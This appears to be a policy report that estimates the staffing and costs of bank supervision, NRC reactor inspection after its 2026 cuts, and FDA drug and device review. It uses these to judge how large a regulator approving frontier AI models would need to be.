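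Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor who now teaches law at Harvard, concludes from the released documents that the supervisors looked almost exclusively at the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how weak its liquidity was. When the bank's own models gave bad results, it changed their assumptions and carried on as before, and the supervisors did not take quick, tough action. A Federal Reserve model in Washington had also indicated a possible liquidity problem, but nobody followed up.

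Some of this was a failure of expertise. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the supervisors assigned to the bank when it was a smaller, fast-growing regional one did not know enough. Adding more people with the same skills might not have helped much.

Tarullo thinks the deeper cause is how agencies manage their examiners. Agency leaders can't watch what each examiner does, so they set priorities, which over time become a checklist. Examiners are safe if they work through the list, but they risk a reprimand if they neglect an item to pursue a concern that isn't on it. If a superior dismisses the concern, the examiner may also lose standing with the bank. Tarullo has raised this with many supervisors, and they have generally answered that the immediate effect on their careers matters more to them than a distant, unlikely bank failure.

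Outsiders can do little to correct this, because they can't see what lenient examiners missed and so don't complain. A bank that thinks its examiners are too harsh can complain to their superiors or to a member of Congress. Politicians often push for leniency too. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to curb risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt growth. Over 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans.

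GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the OCC did not require its large-bank teams to document the internal discussions or the contacts with a bank that led to major decisions. Without these records, it is hard to establish who decided what, and the teams are more open to capture by the banks they supervise. At the FDIC, examiners of two banks told GAO that managers had changed the examiners' conclusions without consulting them or did not welcome dissent.

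The two explanations, too few people and too little action, are related. Tarullo points out that a longer checklist leaves less time for anything that isn't on it, and investigating a new kind of risk takes many hours. A team without enough time for both will finish the checklist, and its leaders will have no way of knowing what else it would have found. Extra staff help only if somebody protects their time for such investigations, because an agency can always lengthen the checklist.

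All this evidence comes from banks that failed. Nobody writes a public report on a bank that survived because an examiner raised a problem, and decisions that looked reasonable at the time look foolish after the bank fails. The studies of hours are a useful check because they include banks that survived, and they suggest that supervision helps on average.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The agencies have since shrunk. The OCC expects to use 2,767 FTE in the 2026 fiscal year, 21 percent fewer than in 2025, and slightly fewer in 2027. If it supervised the same number of institutions, it would have 2.7 FTE for each instead of 3.4. Its spending falls by only 8 percent in 2026, so spending per FTE rises to about $435,000.

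The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. The plan covered only the Board's own division in Washington, which was to shrink from about 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. Those 150 jobs are about 4 percent of the supervisory staff at the Board and the Reserve Banks together, which Tarullo puts at about 3,700 in 2022. The Board's staff matter to the teams at the banks because they help decide on ratings and serious penalties. With fewer of them, a team's request to take action might be reviewed by fewer people or wait longer.

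The agencies have also narrowed what examiners look for. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants them to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on banks' processes and documentation. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval for any examination that compares several banks, the kind of work that took up much of the New York Fed teams' time in 2014.

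There is a case for the new policy. Tarullo, who opposes it, concedes that examiners sometimes issue demands over minor matters to show their superiors that they have checked everything on their list, or press a bank to copy a supposed best practice when its own method works as well. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors arguably made the mistake Bowman describes by studying the bank's procedures while its finances got worse. If examiners dropped the paperwork that protects nobody, a smaller staff could do the important work just as well. The OCC can also point out that in September 2025, 93 percent of its banks had one of the two best overall ratings and 98 percent counted as well capitalized.

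But Silicon Valley Bank also reported capital well above the legal minimum until shortly before it collapsed, so such figures are only limited evidence that a bank is sound. Processes and finances are also hard to separate. Banks use internal models to estimate how much they could lose on trading, and an examiner who stops checking those models because that counts as "process" can no longer trust the financial figures they produce. Tarullo notes that outsiders can't tell whether the agencies have stopped this kind of checking.

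Supervisors were also falling behind before the cuts. The assets of the five largest holding companies grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. Over roughly the same period, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half and the number of OCC examiners by 27 percent. Economies of scale make up for some of that gap, but Tarullo thinks the growth and complexity of the largest companies outweigh them.

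The Federal Reserve study allows a rough estimate of the effect of the OCC's cut. If hours fell in proportion to staff, and the effect were the same at the OCC's banks as at those in the study, a 21 percent cut would raise the average bank's yearly chance of severe stress by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if the OCC mostly cut low-value work, and larger if its best examiners left first.

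In 1983 the supervisor of savings and loan associations in part of the southern US moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff quit rather than move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the associations it oversaw then grew faster and took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and that more of them failed, at greater cost.

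Agencies can hire more staff after a crisis begins, but slowly. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the 2008 crisis, yet Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend estimate that the staff shortage did not begin to ease until 2012 and lasted until about 2014. They calculate that about 10 percent fewer banks would have become distressed if the 2014 staff had been in place from 2007. Eisenbach (2016) reports that when troubled banks need more attention, supervisors take the hours from small banks, not large ones. After 2008, hours at small banks fell by roughly 20 percent while those at large banks rose by about 90 percent, and risk increased more at the small banks than it fell at the large ones.

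## Resident inspectors and inspection hours at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects the country's 95 power reactors, mostly decides how many inspectors it needs by listing what they must look at, estimating how long each item takes and adding up the hours. Bank supervisors instead start with a team and then decide what it should examine. A new AI supervisor could use the NRC's method even with no past teams as a guide, though it would still need some basis for its time estimates.

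The NRC plans inspection hours per site, which can have one, two or three reactors, but charges its main fee per reactor.

### From inspectable areas to hours

Since 2000 the NRC has inspected plants under its Reactor Oversight Process. The program divides plant safety into seven "cornerstones", such as preventing events that could start an accident, keeping emergency equipment ready and protecting the site from sabotage. Under each cornerstone the NRC lists "inspectable areas", the parts of a plant's work that inspectors need to see. The NRC chooses these areas using accident statistics and the judgment of a panel of inspectors and risk analysts, according to its *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Companies report some measures of their own performance, such as unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors concentrate on what those measures don't cover.

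Each area has a written procedure with a minimum number of samples (the individual items an inspector checks) and an estimate of the hours they take. Adding up these estimates gives the site's yearly workload.

When a pump or valve develops a fault, plant engineers have to judge whether it would still work in an emergency. The NRC's procedure *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026) requires inspectors at a two-reactor site to check at least 17 of these decisions a year and budgets 107 to 137 hours for the work, or about six hours per decision. A one-reactor site needs at least 13 checks and 87 hours, and a three-reactor site needs at least 20 checks and 127 hours. Each additional reactor adds only about 20 hours, so larger sites need much less inspection time per reactor.

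Every site gets this baseline program regardless of performance, and poor performers get additional inspections. The NRC treats the hours as planning estimates and revises them as it gains experience. Regional managers review cases where the actual effort differs from the estimate by more than about 10 percent. If a plant has made no important decisions of the kind a check covers in a quarter, the inspector is supposed to skip that check rather than fill a quota with trivial samples.

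The estimates also seem to leave out part of the work. The NRC budgets at least 175 hours for its new engineering inspection, which it says takes two or three people two weeks. For an average team of 2.5, 175 hours is 35 hours per person per week, so the estimate probably excludes preparing the inspection and writing the report.

### Residents and visiting specialists

The NRC began placing inspectors permanently at plants in a 1974 trial, and each operating plant now has at least two. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, these inspectors observe maintenance and tests, respond to events, receive allegations of wrongdoing and assess the plant in public quarterly reports.

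Resident inspectors spend much of their day keeping up with the state of the plant. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2025) sets out the routine. Residents walk through the control room looking for alarms and unexpected readings. They read the operators' logs several times a week and attend the plant's planning meetings. They also tour the areas with the most important equipment, looking for leaks, corrosion, fire hazards and overtired workers. If a single issue will take more than about half an hour, the resident switches to a formal inspection procedure.

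The hours count as direct inspection only then. This explains why two residents together have 2,962 productive hours a year, while the whole baseline program, including work by visiting specialists, took about 2,018 before the recent reform. A count of inspection hours therefore misses much of what a permanent presence provides. Similarly, the New York Fed's records show that staff spent more time on routine monitoring than on deeper projects.

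The specialists, who come from four regional offices, include engineers, security inspectors, radiation experts, emergency planners and people who test reactor operators. The NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) gives a sample plan for a plant whose emergency diesel generators keep failing. The team spends 85 hours on three of the generators, 35 on a cooling water system, 35 on fire protection around the generators and 20 on lessons from other plants. Resident inspectors help choose these subjects because they know what has been going wrong at the plant.

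Resident posts can be hard to keep filled. The NRC offers residents a special pay scale and bonuses for relocating and for staying, yet it reported that staffing fell below 90 percent at seven resident offices in 2025. That was an improvement on earlier years.

### The 2026 cut

In February 2026 the NRC's staff asked its commissioners to approve the largest change to the program since it began. Congress had told the agency in 2024 to look for improvements in its inspections, and President Trump had told it in a 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens. King (2026) set out the proposal in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0014).

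When the inspection program began in 2000, it required about 2,165 inspection hours per site a year. By early 2026 the figure was 2,012 in the text of King's paper and 2,018 in its table. The staff proposed 1,245, a cut of 38 percent. The current figures are for a site with two pressurized water reactors.

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety, including engineering | 1,145 | 797 | −348 |
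| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −138 |
| Problem correction, event follow-up and checks on reported data | 327 | 165 | −162 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** | **−773** |

Some of the cut had already happened. Until July 2025, inspectors normally aimed for a number of samples between a procedure's minimum and maximum, but since then they have aimed for the minimum. The figure of 2,018 hours reflects the old practice, and the figure of 1,245 hours reflects the new one.

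To find the rest, the staff, with some help from AI tools, looked for procedures that overlapped or seldom turned up problems. *Implementation Update* (Crespo, 2026) reports that about 200 inspectors and other staff contributed. The staff proposed ending five of the residents' procedures and moving the most important parts into other procedures. For example, inspectors would check flood protection while checking preparations for bad weather. Several emergency preparedness inspections would take place every two years instead of every year.

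Residents would lose only 232 hours of baseline work, so most of the cut would fall on visiting specialists. The NRC expects residents to use the freed time to help with inspections that specialists used to do alone and to cover for absent colleagues.

The Commission approved the plan on March 25 with two important changes, which *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records. The first concerned engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff wanted to replace them with a single 175-hour inspection every year, but the Commission chose to hold it every three years. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, pushed for this change, arguing that inspectors can sample engineering work through other procedures, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

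The Commission also kept an inspection that the staff wanted to drop from the baseline, in which a visiting team checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. It will now take place every three years instead of every two, use two people instead of four, and cover only the plant's system for correcting problems.

Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, put the effect at about 117 fewer hours a year for engineering and 35 more for the team inspection. The total then becomes:

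**1,245 − 117 + 35 = 1,163 hours per site per year**

That is 42 percent below the old level, although the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, published after the vote, still gives 38 percent. Engineering inspection hours fall by 79 percent, from 280 a year to about 58. The new program took effect on July 1. In September, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026) adjusted the team inspection's hours to fit a single week, so the total may now be slightly lower.

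The Commission approved the security cuts in a separate decision in April. The NRC tests each plant's guards by staging mock attacks. After the current three-year cycle, it will instead watch an exercise that the company runs. Companies can also take a larger part in writing the scenarios. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticizes the change. An AI supervisor would face much the same choice, because watching a developer test its own model takes less labor than testing it independently but gives the developer more influence over what the test covers.

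### The cost behind the visible inspector

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 fee rule uses 1,481 productive hours per full-time equivalent (FTE) and a rate of $337 an hour, so inspection hours can be converted into staff and dollars.

| Two-reactor site | Hours per year | Direct FTE | Cost at $337 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 2,018 | 1.4 | $680,000 |
| Staff proposal | 1,245 | 0.8 | $420,000 |
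| After the Commission's changes | 1,163 | 0.8 | $392,000 |

About $154 of the NRC's $337 hourly rate covers pay and benefits for the people doing the work, $49 covers management and other support within the NRC's programs, and $133 covers agency-wide costs. The agency-wide costs barely fall when inspectors leave, so cutting a tenth of the inspectors saves much less than a tenth of the budget. Between the 2025 and 2026 fee rules, the NRC's direct staff fell by 7 percent and its agency-wide costs by less than 1 percent, which is a large part of why the hourly rate rose from $318 to $337.

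Plants also pay an annual fee of $5,554,000 per reactor, so a two-reactor site pays $11.1 million. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from some excluded activities. It first bills companies for work specific to them, such as inspections and license reviews. For power reactors, these bills should bring in $158.6 million of a $682.4 million budget in 2026, or 23 percent. The NRC divides almost all of the rest equally among the 95 reactors as the annual fee. The fee pays for work that can't be billed to a single company, including research on cracking in reactor parts, computer models of accidents and the agency's information systems. In 2026 it also helps pay for an office move.

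The NRC's fees have to cover its budget, so fewer inspection hours lower the hourly bills but raise the annual fee, unless the budget also shrinks. In 2026 the NRC expected its hourly billing for power reactors to fall by $15.5 million, mainly because it was spending less time on license reviews. This expected drop was one of the main reasons the annual fee rose by $235,000 per reactor.

The next table compares the cost of inspection with the cost of everything else the NRC does. The rows overlap, so they don't add up to a total.

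| Two-reactor site, 2026 | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for 1,163 inspection hours | $179,000 |
| The same hours at the full rate | $392,000 |
| All productive hours of two residents at the full rate | $998,000 |
| Two annual fees | $11.1 million |
| Equal share of the NRC's power reactor budget | $14.4 million |

Baseline inspection at the full rate costs less than 3 percent of the site's share of the budget, and the full cost of two residents is about 7 percent. Resident inspectors are also a small share of the staff. The NRC's reactor safety program has 1,237 direct FTE, or 13 for every operating reactor, although some of them work on new designs.

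These ratios would not apply directly to AI, because much of the NRC's work is licensing and research that an AI supervisor might not do. But a government that budgeted only for the staff it placed inside a developer would probably leave out most of the cost. The NRC also spreads the cost of its research over 95 reactors, while an AI supervisor might have only five developers to share such costs.

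A power company with three two-reactor sites would need about 3,490 hours of baseline inspection a year, or 2.4 direct FTE. It would also have at least six resident inspectors and pay six annual fees totaling $33.3 million.

### The safety record as an argument for cutting

The staff's main argument for fewer hours is that plants have become safer. Scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns) have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Precursor events, which are faults or disruptions that make a serious accident more likely, have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. The NRC grades its findings green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. The average number of findings worse than green was about 70 percent lower from 2015 on than in the previous 15 years. Some reactors closed during this period, but King says the trends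 look essentially the same per reactor.

*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* accepted the argument, noting that performance had improved while inspection hours stayed about the same. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* called the claim of steady hours somewhat misleading, because hours rose to nearly 2,400 per site between 2007 and 2012 before falling to about 2,000. The drop arguably helps the case for cutting, since the record stayed good after hours fell by about 16 percent. But plants also added emergency equipment after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, so it is hard to know how much the inspections mattered. A further cut of 42 percent would also go far beyond anything the NRC has tried under this program.

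The staff also listed likely drawbacks. Without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss latent faults, and with fewer hours they may be slower to notice early signs of declining safety. Smaller teams also share less knowledge, and inspectors with more freedom to choose samples could treat sites unevenly.

Latent faults are the most worrying of these risks because they are the least likely to show up in the safety record. A backup pump with a design error can sit idle for years without causing an emergency shutdown, then fail the first time the plant needs it. Engineering inspections exist largely to find such errors, and the Commission cut them by 79 percent.

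More generally, a good record under inspection doesn't show what the record would have been without it. Plants may maintain their equipment well partly because they expect someone to check, and inspectors may have caught small problems that would otherwise have grown into the events the NRC counts. Accidents and serious findings would be less common if inspection works, but also if plants have become so safe that inspection no longer matters.

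To tell these explanations apart, the NRC would need to compare similar plants that received different amounts of inspection for reasons unrelated to their safety. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend could do this for banks because supervisors' hours varied with things like the needs of neighboring banks. The NRC's baseline is much the same for every site of a given size, which is fair to the plants but leaves little variation to compare. King concedes that the trends can't establish exactly how many hours effective inspection requires. The record also doesn't show that plants needed 2,018 hours.

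Some of the measures also depend on the amount of inspection. Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered, so the low count is not good evidence that plants were unusually safe that year. Scrams are a better measure because they occur whether or not an inspector is present.

The staff's case against the team inspection had a similar weakness. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants identify and correct problems, more than under any other. Twelve were white, and residents and regional inspectors found all twelve during daily work and follow-up of particular issues, not during the large team inspection. This is a fair reason to move hours toward the residents.

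But with only twelve white findings, a team expected to make one in ten of them would still have a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) of making none. Crowell also objected that the staff had misread the inspection's purpose, which is to check whether a plant's own system for catching problems works. When that system works, the plant fixes its problems before they become serious enough to rate white.

The Commission kept a smaller version of the inspection partly for this reason, and another change approved at the same time makes it more important. Inspectors used to document many problems that could have affected safety but hadn't yet. They will now generally treat a problem as minor unless it has had some actual impact, such as putting emergency equipment out of action. Plants must still correct minor problems, but public inspection reports won't list them as findings. The number of green findings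 will probably fall even if plants are no safer, so it will be a poor guide to whether the cut was wise.

The NRC plans to review the whole program by December 2028 and the engineering inspection 24 months after it starts. If the three-year schedule is spread evenly, about a third of sites will not yet have had the new engineering inspection at the 24-month review. Serious events are also too rare for the NRC to tell quickly whether cutting inspection hours makes them more frequent. Suppose the country's plants have ten precursor events a year and the cut raises the true rate by 20 percent. The expected number over two years would rise from 20 to 24, but chance alone commonly moves such a count by four or five. Cutting hours at a random half of the sites first would have given the NRC a fairer comparison, though detecting a modest effect would still take years.

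National averages can also hide a single dangerous plant. In 2002, two years into the program, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have severe corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel. Crowell cites this as evidence that individual companies can go wrong even in a mature industry. Crowell also recalls that inquiries into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident faulted the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting those already running. In its March decision, the Commission told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency shifts resources toward it.

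## Reviewer hours per drug or device application at the FDA

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors watch businesses that are already running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. The company runs and pays for the trials and submits the results. FDA specialists then check the evidence by a set deadline.

The law gives the FDA 180 days to review an application, but in practice the agency works to longer deadlines that it negotiates with the industry it regulates. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees. According to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the fees paid for more reviewers to clear a backlog of overdue applications, and in return the agency promised to meet specific goals. The two sides renegotiate the goals every five years, and the next agreements must reach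 Congress by January 15, 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*.

The FDA aims to decide 90 percent of applications for drugs with a new active ingredient and for biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) within 12 months of submission. The goal is eight months for "priority" applications, which are for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

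### One application and its reviewers

In late 2023 the drug company Regeneron asked the FDA for approval to sell Lynozyfic, a biologic for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The FDA gave the application priority review.

A project manager runs the schedule for such an application. The team has 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. A medical officer, usually a physician, then weighs the benefits in the trials against the harms, and a statistician checks the company's analyses against the underlying data. A toxicologist studies the animal tests. A clinical pharmacologist examines the dose and how the body processes the drug. Chemists, biologists and microbiologists judge whether the factory can make consistent, uncontaminated batches, and investigators may visit the factory and some of the clinics that ran the trials. Safety specialists check that doctors won't confuse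 the drug's name with another and plan how to watch for side effects after approval. A team leader combines these reviews, and a senior official signs the decision.

The FDA turned down Regeneron's drug Lynozyfic after eight months. Regeneron said the only obstacle was a contractor's factory, where inspectors had found problems while checking another company's product. Regeneron resubmitted 4.7 months later, and the FDA approved the drug after another 5.7 months. Second rounds like this are common. Early figures for fiscal year 2024 applications (the year to September 2024) show that the FDA approved 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round.

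The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives the FTE that each office devoted to the drug program. The largest offices involved in a typical review were:

| Office | Main work | FTE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New Drugs | Medicine, toxicology, project management | 1,313 |
| Translational Sciences | Statistics, clinical pharmacology | 597 |
| Pharmaceutical Quality | Chemistry, manufacturing | 443 |
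| Surveillance and Epidemiology | Drug safety, names, medication errors | 268 |
| Pharmaceutical Quality Operations | Factory inspection | 128 |

A separate center reviews vaccines, gene therapies and some other biologics.

### From 4 to 33 people per application

Nearly all staff in the FDA's drug and biologics centers must record how they spend their time, so the agency can report the average hours per application. The three-year average was 7,849 hours for a biologic or a drug with a new active ingredient, and 2,922 hours for other new-drug applications, such as those for a new form of an existing drug.

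The FDA converts hours to staff at 2,080 paid hours per FTE, which gives 3.8 FTE for a major application and 1.4 for a lesser one. If the recorded hours include only time spent on the review, dividing by 1,481 productive hours per FTE is better and gives 5.3 and 2.0 FTE.

The FDA's cost figures imply more labor than that. In fiscal 2024 the agency spent $290.4 million reviewing 76 major applications, or $3.8 million each, according to the FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The whole drug program spent about $354,000 per FTE that year, so $3.8 million would pay for almost 11 FTE. The difference presumably covers managers, computer systems and other shared costs that nobody records against a particular drug.

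Even the cost figure covers only a small part of the program. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts the total at 5,153 FTE and $1.76 billion. Companies filed 157 original applications that year, 75 of them major. At the average hours, reviewing all 157 would take:

**75 × 7,849 + 82 × 2,922 ≈ 828,000 hours**

That is about 400 full-time equivalents at 2,080 hours a year each, or 560 at 1,481 hours. The work the public thinks of as drug approval takes only 8 to 11 percent of the program's labor.

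| Way of counting | FTE per application |
|---|---|
| Recorded hours, major application, at 2,080 per FTE | 3.8 |
| The same hours at 1,481 per FTE | 5.3 |
| Full cost of review, major application | 11 |
| Whole program, divided by all original applications | 33 |

Staff spend much of the remaining time on work that comes before an application. A company needs the FDA's permission to start testing a new drug on people, and it can ask for meetings about how to design its trials. Other staff write guidance, do research, inspect factories or watch for side effects after approval. The program also reviews changes to drugs already on sale. Companies requested over 3,700 of these changes in fiscal 2025, about 24 for every original application.

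An agency that staffed only to the 3.8 figure would have people to read applications, but nobody to tell companies what to include in them or to notice when an approved product harms people.

The cost per application also varies with the number of applications. The fee for a priority review voucher rose 89 percent in a single year, which Citeline's *US FDA's New Voucher Fee Reveals Standard, Priority Review Cost Spike* attributes to fewer applications and higher total review costs in fiscal 2023. The FDA still pays its staff when it receives fewer applications, so each one looks more expensive.

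The FDA bases that voucher fee on the extra cost of a faster review, but it has never measured that cost. It assumes that compressing ten months of work into six multiplies the cost by 10/6, or 1.67, and estimates $2.8 million for a standard review and $4.7 million for a priority one. The FDA cites research that supports a multiplier between 1.48 and 2.35, but the arithmetic behind the 1.67 seems to confuse the number of people working at once with the total hours they work. Doing the same work in six months takes 1.67 times as many people at once, but it takes more total hours only if the rush makes people less efficient or the drugs are harder to judge.

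### What companies pay

From October 2026 a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical data and half as much for one without, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product on the market, up to five per application.

The first of these fees is close to the $3.8 million cost of a review, but mostly by coincidence. The FDA pools the fees and aims to collect 80 percent of them from products already on sale. In fiscal 2025, no fee was paid on 43 percent of applications, weighted by fee size, mostly because they were for rare diseases. Fees can also serve other policies. For the next five-year agreement, the FDA has proposed halving the application fee for companies that run at least one early trial in the United States, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment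 letter*.

Fees cover 77 percent of the drug program's costs, and a formula raises them when the workload grows. This "capacity planning adjustment" estimates how much money the FDA needs to keep up with a sustained rise in submissions, using forecasts that are based on recent data and reviewed by managers. The adjustment added $23.9 million to the revenue target in fiscal 2024 and $1.5 million in fiscal 2025. An AI regulator whose workload could double in a year would want a similar adjustment, but extra money doesn't guarantee more reviewers. By the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA's drug center had filled one of the four reviewer posts set up under the adjustment, and the biologics center had added none.

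Medical devices have a separate fee program with a much wider range of reviews. A high-risk device such as a pacemaker needs a full application with its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. A device similar to one already on sale needs only a "510(k)" notification, while a new kind of device with lower risks can take a middle route called De Novo. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists fees of $636,732 for a full application, $28,653 for a 510(k) and $191,020 for De Novo. These fees don't measure labor either, because the law sets the 510(k) and De Novo fees as percentages of the full application fee.

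The device program cost $682.6 million in fiscal 2025, and fees covered 60 percent of it, according to the FDA's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report*. The device center spent $578 million of that. It received 21,780 submissions in 2025, according to MedTech Dive, so it spent an average of about $27,000 per submission. If its staff cost as much per person as the drug program's, that pays for 0.08 FTE, or roughly 160 paid hours including overhead. Like the average staffing per bank, this figure mostly reflects the many small cases and doesn't show how much work the few hard ones take.

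### Decisions made just before a deadline

A deadline limits how long reviewers can spend on an application, so a short-staffed team has to look less closely or finish late. The FDA approved 22 applications for biologics and drugs with new active ingredients in the first round of a standard review in fiscal 2025. It approved 19 of them between 11.5 and 12 months after submission, two late, and one clearly early.

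*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

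FDA staff disputed the data and said they could not reproduce the result. The researchers corrected the data and stood by their conclusion. In a follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggest that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when the specialists combine their findings.

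Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would end up near the deadline and cause more trouble later even if nobody rushed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison group also included drugs that missed their deadlines, which should have been harder still. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) avoid part of the problem by looking at calendar dates, which have little to do with a drug's difficulty. They found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more serious side effects.

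Delay also hurts patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval under the fee program saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000. By those estimates, the deadlines did more good than harm, even if they caused some mistakes. An AI regulator could not assume the same balance, because wrongly approving a very capable model might do far more damage than wrongly approving a drug.

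These studies measure timing, not how many hours each reviewer had. The best evidence that staffing matters comes from Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), who found that having more staff made FDA approvals faster, whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. More reviewers would probably reduce the rush before a deadline, but nobody has shown by how much. The FDA has also given itself more time since the period the 2008 study covers. Since 2012, the review clock for most novel drugs has started after the 60-day completeness check instead of at submission.

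### The staff losses of 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs and said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors. Other employees left voluntarily, and a government-wide hiring pause made them hard to replace.

The drug program's total FTE nevertheless rose by 3 percent that year, from 5,001 to 5,153. Most of the increase came from the biologics center and from headquarters, where the FDA estimates FTE from average costs because most staff don't record their time. FTE also includes paid leave, so the total may include departing staff whom the agency was still paying.

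Some review offices shrank while others grew. The Office of New Drugs, the largest, lost 1.6 percent of its full-time-equivalent staff on the program, the Office of Pharmaceutical Quality lost 3.6 percent, and the factory inspection office lost 18 percent. The Office of Translational Sciences, which includes the statisticians, gained 2.7 percent, and the biologics center's offices for vaccines and for cell and gene therapies each gained about 12 percent. The FDA hired 24 people toward its five-year hiring commitment to the industry, compared with 100 the year before, and still had 58 of those positions to fill.

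The FDA says that unusually high attrition reduced its review capacity and caused it to miss some review goals. By September 30, 2025, it was meeting eight of its ten goals for applications received that year, down from all ten the year before. It missed each of the other two because of a single late review in a small category. The FDA had finished only 4 of the year's 30 standard reviews of major applications, so it is too early for these results to be reassuring.

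In one of the late decisions, the FDA approved Ekterly, a treatment for attacks of hereditary swelling, after 12.5 months instead of 12. Its maker, KalVista, said the agency had blamed a heavy workload and limited resources.

Devices show a similar pattern. According to MedTech Dive, the device center authorized 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 the year before. It also received 5 percent more submissions but issued fewer policy documents. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows no missed review goals for that fiscal year's devices, but 14 of the 15 goals with enough submissions to measure were still undecided.

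So far the staff losses have had little measurable effect on review times. But the FDA made commitments to the industry about review times, so managers have a strong incentive to protect them at the expense of other work. Review times don't reflect unpublished guidance, missed factory inspections or careless reviews, and a safety problem in a drug approved in 2025 may take years to emerge. The FDA has also given its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the losses. The program's financial report for fiscal 2026, due by late January 2027, should show whether total staff numbers have fallen since.

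### Would an AI regulator need less?

Several AI researchers and heads of AI companies have supported a similar system for AI, in which a developer would need a regulator's approval to release a powerful model. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed version, modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan tests for each one. After the tests, the regulator would approve the model for particular uses or reject it.

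*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator of frontier AI "would hardly require a comparable budget" to the FDA's. In 2024 the FDA planned to spend $4.6 billion on medical product safety, covering about 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so few reviews would be under way at once.

The conclusion is probably right, but counting products is a poor way to reach it, because most of the 30,000 products the FDA oversees have been on sale for years and need little attention. Spread evenly, the FDA's $4.6 billion comes to about $153,000 per product. At that rate, a regulator reviewing ten frontier models a year would get $1.5 million, enough for four or five people. A new drug, however, costs $3.8 million to review, and ten models at that price would cost $38 million. If the regulator also needed a supporting program in the same proportion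 as the FDA's, with 33 FTE per application, it would need about 330 people and $112 million.

That is still only 2.4 percent of $4.6 billion, and the regulator would need over 400 such reviews a year to reach the FDA's figure. *Certified Safe* is therefore right about the budget by a wide margin, as long as the law covers only a handful of developers. But a government that budgeted by the number of products would provide less than a fiftieth of what the FDA's full program suggests.

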